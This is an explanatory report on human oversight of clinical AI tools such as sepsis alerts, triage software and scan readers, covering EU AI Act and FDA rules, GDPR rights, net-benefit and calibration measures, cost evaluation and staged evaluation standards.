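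Some critics, among them Abulibdeh and colleagues, think better screens and training can't repair this form of oversight. In a *Lancet* viewpoint, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises in *Who's really in the loop?*, they argue that having a human in the loop reassures people more than it protects them. They say AI can spread existing inequities on a much larger scale, and a single reviewer, who is assumed to be neutral, is badly placed to see harms to people in several disadvantaged groups at once. They add that clinicians rarely have the time or freedom to question an output properly.

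The cost-based care programme score is evidence for the second reason, since doctors who saw one patient at a time corrected little of its disparity. The viewpoint also warns that rules that assume a reviewer is always available are unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large numbers of patients, and could add to the risk. For example, a flagged patient might wait hours for approval because no reviewer is free.

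The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. In the *BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this makes clinicians the final guarantors of a system's safety and shifts responsibility away from its developers. The recommendation also assumes that a doctor already at the limit of her attention can reliably find errors in software whose workings she can't see.

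Human oversight in some hospitals is more than the "symbolic" check that critics describe. Doctors who evaluated TREWS alerts confirmed sepsis in only 38% of them, so they were not approving everything. In LungIMPACT, human readers reported an abnormality in 22 patients with lung cancer whose X-rays the AI had left unmarked. The critics have a stronger case about patients whom nobody flags and about unfairness that shows only across many cases, because a reviewer at the bedside cannot see either.

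Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI output as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving legal liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. Moving liability would make those who choose the threshold and the staffing more accountable for errors. Clinicians might check the AI's output less carefully if they no longer bore the consequences, but they might also judge it more honestly, because they would have less to fear if they rejected a flag that turned out to be right.

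The ISRCTN-registered trial *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* has four groups of doctors who make diagnoses with the same AI. Doctors in one group are told they are solely responsible, and those in another that they share responsibility equally with the AI. Those in a third are reminded of responsibility whenever their judgement differs from the AI's, and those in a fourth are told nothing about it. The trial may provide some evidence of how doctors' beliefs about their responsibility affect what they do, but it won't show how a court would divide the blame.

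### The case for less human review

Another response to the critics is to accept that human review often fails and conclude that hospitals should sometimes do without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites studies in which an AI working alone did better on complex medical reasoning than clinicians who could consult the same AI. These results contradict the "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a person with a computer will do better than either alone.

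Human review can make results worse even when the reviewer does more than approve the AI's answers. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A doctor reviews them all and changes 13 answers, correcting four of the ten errors but wrongly overturning nine of the 90 correct answers. This leaves 85 correct cases, five fewer than without her review.

A score that counts every case equally can't show whether patients would be better off without her, because some errors do more harm than others. If the four errors she corrected were missed heart attacks and the nine she added were unnecessary blood tests, the hospital should keep her.

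The direct evidence is also weaker than the argument suggests. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored slightly higher than the physicians who used it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The design of the software also mattered, since an ordinary LLM brought no significant improvement in an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that used the same cases. In a written case, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen what to record. *Why are humans still in the loop* concedes that such tests do not reflect all of clinical practice, and calls for studies in live clinical settings.

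Reducing human review is easiest to defend where a hospital has compared full and reduced review on real patients and can later identify the cases that were missed. Breast screening comes close to meeting these conditions because cancers eventually appear and registries record them, but nearly every mammogram still had one human reader. Emergency triage is much further from meeting them because a hospital may never learn what happened to the patients it sent home. Ending review of low-risk cases would free staff for other cases, but the hospital would first need a way to count the misses.

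### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
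- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The article's whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

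Three of the four conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set appear here: knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. The fourth, time, is missing unless "support" includes it. A hospital could therefore give a trained nurse a stop button and 200 flags to review in four hours, and still argue that it complied. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, given how the trained physicians in Pakistan performed. The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, but nothing similar for triage. For those systems, Article 14 generally forbids any action on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

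Hospital software can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including emergency healthcare patient triage systems and software that ranks emergency calls. Annex I lists product safety laws, including those for medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for both, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

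| Route | Hospital example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, sensitive uses | Software that suggests a triage level in an emergency department | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, regulated products | Many programs that flag suspicious scans | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

European hospitals are therefore not yet under Article 14, and many of the tools they use today may stay outside it for years. The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its developer significantly changes the design after the relevant date. This exemption covers the whole type and model, so a hospital could buy an old design in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This deadline would apply to systems intended for public hospitals if those hospitals count as public authorities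 for this purpose. A developer that regularly retrains its model may also have trouble telling when a change becomes significant.

The same regulation could narrow the duties for medical devices. By August 2027 the European Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may then limit certain requirements of the AI Act, including those on human oversight. These limits must not lower the overall level of protection.

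The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Because the duty covers all AI systems, a hospital might satisfy it with a short online course that would not teach a nurse when the sepsis score is unreliable.

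Software that forecasts beds or plans operating lists probably falls outside both routes. Under the regulation, a function that serves only efficiency or convenience does not make something a safety component. Another Annex III entry covers software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare, and might apply to some waiting-list tools. For most decisions about beds and staff, however, the hospital itself will choose what oversight to arrange, if any.

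### The FDA's line between advice and a device

American law asks whether decision-support software is a medical device at all. If it is, the FDA can regulate it. If it isn't, the developer does not need the agency's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, explains the four criteria that software for health professionals must meet to stay outside device regulation:

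1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

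Every program that analyzes scans fails the first criterion, even if it only reorders a reading list. A ward score based on routine vital signs can pass, because the FDA does not usually treat occasional measurements as a pattern. A score that uses continuous readings from a monitor would fail.

According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, the FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. National Law Review adds that the agency will also consider how automated the software is. An example in the guidance may show where the FDA draws the line. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software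 predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a focus of the agency's oversight.

By this reasoning, an alert that predicts sepsis within the next few hours is probably a device, and so is a score that predicts a move to intensive care within 12 hours. The boundary is less clear for slower decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that earlier guidance dealt with time pressure under the third criterion, and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". A bed forecast is unlikely to be a device because it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone.

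The FDA therefore treats lack of time as a reason to check the software more closely, which the EU's Article 14 does not explicitly do. But the fourth criterion concerns what the developer intends the professional to be able to do, so a developer can meet it with clear labels that describe the data, the tests and the known limitations, even if nurses in a busy department never read them. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations showed clinicians the basis for a biased model's advice, but most of the harm from that advice remained.

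The FDA has a separate regulation for programs that only prioritise scans, which it calls "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". These programs may alert clinicians to a suspicious scan, but they may not mark a location on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. Normal reading remains the default for every patient. Software that cleared X-rays without a human reader would need a different kind of authorisation. The triage regulation ensures that someone eventually reads a scan in which the software missed a problem, but it doesn't limit how long that patient waits.

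### When a clinician's signature removes a patient's right

European data protection law gives rights to the person whom the decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) points out that most clinical AI falls outside this article because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is meant to protect patients, may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

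Suppose triage software suggests level 4 for a man with chest pain, and the nurse confirms it after three seconds. The decision is formally hers, so Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply. It might have applied if the software had assigned the level without her. Her confirmation may therefore have deprived the man of a legal right, even though it made little difference to his care.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a loan. If courts applied that reasoning to hospitals, a triage level that nurses nearly always accept could also come under Article 22 of the GDPR. However, the case concerned credit, and a nurse who can examine the patient has more information than a bank clerk who sees only a score.

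The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation of decisions based on the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. This should cover emergency triage, but not a scan-reading program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so patients probably can't make much use of this right before then.

Neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation of a clinical decision would contain. Ankolekar gives the example of a radiologist whose software rates a lung nodule as 87% likely to be cancer and highlights part of the image. If the patient asks why, the radiologist can repeat the number and point to the highlighted area, but she doesn't know the reason either. If she has already deferred to the software, her explanation will only repeat its conclusion. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the software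 recommends, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly and what the alternatives are. For a man in a waiting room, it might be most useful to know simply that software helped rank him as low priority and whom to tell if his pain gets worse. He could then help catch the software's errors.

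## Criteria for judging efficiency and patient outcomes

A hospital can judge a tool by five criteria: how accurate its scores are, whether staff decide differently because of it, whether care comes sooner, what resources it uses or frees, and whether patients do better. These form a sequence, and a gain at one step can disappear at the next, as in LungIMPACT, where faster reports did not lead to faster diagnoses. Each step also has a corresponding harm that the hospital should measure alongside the gain.

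| Link | Example of a gain | What the gain leaves open | Harm to measure beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The score ranks septic patients higher | Whether staff learn anything new | Missed cases |
| Decisions | Nurses give more critically ill patients high priority | Whether doctors see those patients sooner | Under-triage |
| Speed | Radiologists read flagged scans earlier | Whether the next step also comes earlier | Delay to unflagged patients |
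| Resources | Patients spend less time in the department | Whether anyone uses the freed time, and whether care is as good | Extra tests and staff workload |
| Outcome | Fewer patients die | Which part of the programme was responsible | Return visits, and deaths among unflagged patients |

A hypothetical example shows how an alert can detect most cases of sepsis but prevent few deaths. Of 1,000 admissions, 50 have sepsis and the alert flags 40 of them. Doctors are already treating 30 of the 40. Staff respond promptly to seven of the other ten alerts, and prompt treatment saves one in 20 of the patients who get it. The alert therefore prevents 0.35 deaths per 1,000 admissions. Raising its sensitivity from 80% to 90% would increase this to about 0.39, if doctors were already treating the same share of flagged patients. Responding promptly to all ten alerts instead would increase it to 0.5.

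If 2% of admissions end in death, a trial would need about 2.5 million admissions per group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 0.35 deaths per 1,000 admissions. Most hospitals will therefore have to judge a tool partly by measures that come before patient outcomes, such as time to treatment. This is reasonable where other research connects the measure to patients' health, as it does for minutes saved before stroke treatment. A shorter stay in the emergency department is weaker evidence, because sending sick people home too early also shortens it.

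### Measuring the harms

Under-triage can look negligible if the hospital divides by the number of low-priority patients instead of the number of critically ill patients. Suppose nurses put 400 patients in the lowest triage levels, and two of them turn out to be critically ill. That is only 0.5% of the low-priority patients, but if the department had ten critically ill patients in all, nurses under-triaged 20% of them. Return visits help to find under-triaged patients, and the Mayo Clinic trial counted returns within 72 hours. However, a hospital's own records will usually miss people who go somewhere else.

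For unflagged patients, the hospital needs to know the average wait, the longest waits, and the waits of those who turned out to be seriously ill.

Extra tests prompted by software can delay care for patients it never assessed. In the conference panel covered by Becker's Hospital Review, Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine gave the example of software that finds possible heart disease on a CT scan or heart tracing. The patient then needs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and may have to wait for it. If a clinic has 100 echocardiogram slots and 95 referrals a week, 20 extra weekly referrals from the software would add 15 patients a week to the backlog. After ten weeks, everyone referred would wait about a week and a half longer, including patients referred by their own doctors. Michael Pfeffer said that before Stanford installs a tool, it calculates what the extra work would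 require, such as how many more cardiologists it would have to employ.

Workload can also move from one group of staff to another. A tool that saves a radiologist an hour a day isn't efficient if ward nurses spend two more hours answering its alerts.

### Net benefit

To weigh the patients an alert finds against the false alarms it raises, a hospital has to decide how many false alarms it would accept for each true case. The AUC does not reflect this trade-off. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* and pointed out that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because it does not account for the harm each error does.

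Net benefit does take account of it. The calculation starts from p, the risk at which a doctor would act. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives p from the good that treatment does a patient with the disease (P) and the harm it does a patient without it (L). For a patient whose risk is exactly p, the expected good, p × P, equals the expected harm, (1 − p) × L, so

p / (1 − p) = L / P

If treating a septic patient does nine times as much good as treating someone without sepsis does harm, p is 10%, and the doctor should accept up to nine false positives for each true one. Net benefit subtracts the false positives at that rate, where N is the number of patients:

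net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

For the alert with 40 true and 95 false positives among 1,000 patients, this gives

40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × (0.10/0.90) = 0.029

This is as good as finding 29 septic patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. Treating all 1,000 patients would cover all 50 with sepsis but also 950 without it, for a net benefit of −0.056. Treating nobody gives a net benefit of 0. According to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a model adds clinical value only if it beats both policies.

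The result depends on p. The table also includes the stricter version of the alert, with 30 true and 38 false positives.

| Risk at which staff would act (p) | Original alert | Stricter alert | Acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.029 | 0.026 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.021 | −0.188 |
| 30% | −0.001 | 0.014 | −0.357 |

The original alert is better up to a p of about 15%, and the stricter one is better above that. A graph of net benefit against p is called a decision curve. Analysts normally change the model's threshold along with p, but in the table each alert's threshold stays fixed.

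Doctors can reasonably disagree about the threshold p. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous, to help surgeons choose between more extensive and more conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5%, equivalent to accepting 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, equivalent to accepting 1.5. A hospital could therefore check whether a tool is useful across the range of thresholds its staff consider reasonable.

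The right p also depends on the action. Checking on a patient is much less of a burden than a course of antibiotics, so it justifies a lower p. At Michigan, the first Epic sepsis model had a net benefit of about 0.004 at a p of 10%, counting all 843 septic patients it flagged as true positives. Counting only the 183 whose antibiotics were late as true positives, and the other 6,788 flagged patients as false positives, gives −0.015. On the second count, the alert avoids a negative net benefit only if staff think it worth checking a patient with a 2.6% chance of needing their help.

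The formula for net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight. On a busy ward, the thirtieth false alarm of a shift probably does more harm than the first, because by then a nurse has to leave another patient to answer it.

### Calibration and results by patient group

Staff can compare a patient's risk with p only if the software estimates that risk accurately. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every risk in the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged but put even a woman who almost certainly had cancer below the threshold for more extensive surgery.

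Calibration matters less for a tool that only sorts a list, but a bed forecast depends on it. In the earlier example, the predicted admission risks of the ten emergency patients added up to 4.8 beds. If every true risk were a third lower than predicted, the patients would be in the same order, but the hospital should expect to need only 3.2 beds.

A model can also be better than another at ordering patients but worse at estimating their risks. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had a higher AUC (0.67 compared with 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. Comparing the models' net benefit at the level of risk where a man would choose a biopsy can show which one a doctor should use, which neither AUC nor calibration can show.

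The simplest calibration check divides the number of cases that occurred by the number the model predicted. A calibration plot compares the two numbers at each level of predicted risk. Either check can look perfect for a whole hospital even when the model is wrong about particular groups of patients.

| | Patients given a 20% risk | Patients with sepsis | Observed cases ÷ predicted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
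| Group A | 100 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Group B | 100 | 28 | 1.4 |
| Both groups | 200 | 40 | 1.0 |

If staff act at a risk of 25%, the model flags none of the 200 patients, although the true risk in group B is above 25%. The hospital would need a fairly large sample to be sure, because 28 cases in 100 patients are compatible with a true risk of about 20% to 37%. It should also compare the groups' waits, under-triage and return visits, since a well-calibrated model can still lead to unequal care, as the double-booking example showed.

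The check also has to use the right outcome. A calibration plot against cost, for example, would have made the care programme score look fair.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that researchers report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a graph of the predicted risks for patients with and without the condition. The F1 score, a common measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, failed both of their tests because a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with correct probabilities, and because the score does not weigh false positives and false negatives by the harm they do.

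### Judging staff and software together

All these measures can describe the software alone, but patients' care depends on the decisions staff make with it. A hospital therefore needs to know how often staff accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, including when they find a sick patient the software didn't flag. It also needs to know whether staff using the software do better than either staff or the software alone.

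The table applies this to the 1,000 admissions, with invented figures for the staff.

| Who decides | Septic patients treated (of 50) | Others treated (of 950) | Net benefit at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 40 | 95 | 0.029 |
| Staff alone | 35 | 36 | 0.031 |
| Careful staff with the alert | 43 | 45 | 0.038 |
| Deferential staff with the alert | 40 | 90 | 0.030 |

The careful staff act on 38 of the 40 correct flags, reject 55 of the 95 false ones and find five of the ten missed patients. The deferential staff act on 39 of the correct flags but reject only six false ones and find one missed patient. Both groups also treat a few unflagged patients by mistake. The deferential staff accept correct advice slightly more often than the careful staff and do slightly better than the alert alone, but they would have done better without the alert. A study can show this only if it includes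 a group of staff working without the alert.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its results. The doctor in the earlier example corrected four of an AI's ten errors. If all errors are equally serious, she would have improved the results only if she had wrongly overturned fewer than four correct answers. If the AI had been right in 98 of the 100 cases and she had still corrected 40% of its errors, overturning even one correct answer would have made the results worse on average. The physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

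A hospital can estimate these rates from a sample of cases in which staff record a first judgement before they see the advice, since it can't plant dangerous errors in the care of real patients to measure them. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, recommends that researchers document from the start how clinicians review, override or act on advice, without waiting until they have established the model's accuracy.

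### What a 5% gain in efficiency is worth

Hospitals also judge efficiency by financial gain, which depends on whose money they count. In their economic evaluation of TriageGO, Levin and colleagues calculated the price at which a hospital would break even on a tool. For a tool that makes an emergency department 5% more efficient, that price was $66.02 per visit with one accounting method and $4.69 with another.

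In both methods, the average visit before the tool brought in $1,698 and cost an estimated $1,600, leaving $98. Both also assume that the department is full and that patients are waiting for any space that opens up, so a 5% gain leads to 5% more visits.

Levin and colleagues treat 70% of the cost of a visit as fixed, since the building and basic staff have to be there day and night. Another 20%, for supplies and medicines, rises with the number of visits. The last 10% is adjustable labour, such as overtime and agency nurses. It depends on the total hours of care, which hardly change if more patients each stay for less time. An extra visit therefore costs the hospital about $320 and brings in $1,698, a gain of $1,378. Five extra visits per 100 add a net $6,890, or about $65.60 for each of the 105 visits. The published figure is slightly higher, probably because the model also includes a small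 saving on overtime.

The public-policy method assigns the full average cost to every visit. Five extra visits then bring in only $490 (5 × $98), or about $4.70 for each of the 105 visits.

If there are no extra patients, the gain is much smaller under either method.

| | 5% more visits | No extra visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital accounting | $66.02 | $8.00 |
| Public-policy accounting | $4.69 | Nothing |

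The $8.00 is 5% of the $160 per visit spent on adjustable labour, and the hospital saves it only if managers cut overtime or agency shifts.

The three departments that used TriageGO had about 180,000 visits a year after they introduced it. At that volume, a tool with a 5% effect would be worth almost $12 million a year under hospital accounting and about $850,000 under public-policy accounting.

Levin and colleagues conclude that the public-policy method substantially underestimates the value to hospitals. Their conclusion is right for a manager with spare capacity this year, but costs that are fixed this year may not stay fixed, because a department with 10% more visits may eventually need more nurses. The extra $1,698 comes from patients and insurers, so it is income for the hospital but not a gain for society. If the patient would otherwise have gone to another hospital, that hospital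 loses the income. A hospital with a fixed public budget might get nothing for an extra visit and still have to pay the $320.

Neither method puts a value on patients' health, and the evaluation leaves out costs elsewhere in the hospital and depends on the earlier before-and-after study. Under hospital accounting, the three departments' surplus rose by $12.6 million over 180 days, but that calculation attributes every additional visit to the tool, including visits by patients who would have come anyway.

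Danaher, whose subsidiary sells TriageGO, funded the evaluation. Six of the eight researchers declare ties to Danaher companies, and the team had no formal analysis plan before it began. The conclusion that hospitals should use the method with the higher figure suits the seller. But the team has published its spreadsheet, so a hospital can redo the calculation with its own costs and a smaller effect.

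### From silent running to monitoring

A hospital can collect evidence on the links of the chain in stages, exposing few patients to risk until more is known. Researchers have agreed on reporting standards for most of these stages.

| Stage | What the hospital can learn | Reporting standard |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Accuracy, calibration and the number of alerts on local patients | TRIPOD+AI |
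| Small supervised use | Whether staff use the tool, how their decisions change and what goes wrong | DECIDE-AI |
| Controlled trial | Whether care is faster or patients do better | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring | Whether the results last | None of these three |

During silent running, the software can't influence the treatments or diagnoses used to test it, and the hospital can calculate net benefit on its own patients. Under TRIPOD+AI, which covers studies of prediction models, researchers define the outcome and the period the model predicts, explain how they handled missing data, and state which measures they used and why. They also describe any steps they took to make the model fair and say whether they assessed the outcome the same way across social groups.

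During small-scale supervised use, the scores start to affect real patients, and an experienced clinician can check each decision. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out the DECIDE-AI checklist for this stage. Researchers report how often staff used the system, when and why they departed from its advice, and whether the advice changed their minds. They also report changes to the workflow, errors and harms, and how users' performance changed with experience. Researchers may still modify the system if they report each change, and a comparison group is optional because the study is usually too small to show a benefit.

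The experts who wrote the checklist left out trust and interpretability because there is no accepted way to measure either, and they dropped health economics as a separate subject. Vasey and colleagues still consider it essential to understand how trust changes over time, partly to decide when a trial should start collecting data. Doctors' use of SHAKED, for example, fell by more than half in four weeks, so a trial that ended after the first week would have missed most of the decline.

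Before the controlled trial, the hospital should fix the software version, the response to each alert and the main outcome, and choose a harm to measure as well. If it plans to install the tool on every ward anyway, it can randomise the order in which wards start. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the general reporting standard for randomised trials to create CONSORT-AI. Researchers who follow it state which version they tested, how they dealt with missing or poor-quality data, what skills users needed, and how the output contributed to decisions. They also report any analysis of the system's errors, or justify not having done one.

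A study can follow a reporting standard and still be weak. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign of sound methods. But a complete report at least lets readers see what the researchers compared.

Monitoring a tool in use is harder than evaluating it in the first silent run, because staff now act on the scores and can prevent the outcomes that the model predicted. One solution is to keep the alerts silent for a small, randomly chosen share of wards or weeks, which preserves a comparison group. This is easy to defend while the benefit is uncertain, but much harder once a good trial has shown that the alerts save lives. After a major software update, the hospital should run the tool silently again, since the earlier results apply to the old version. If the hospital changes only what staff do after an alert, the accuracy figures may still hold, but the hospital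 needs to supervise and test the new response.
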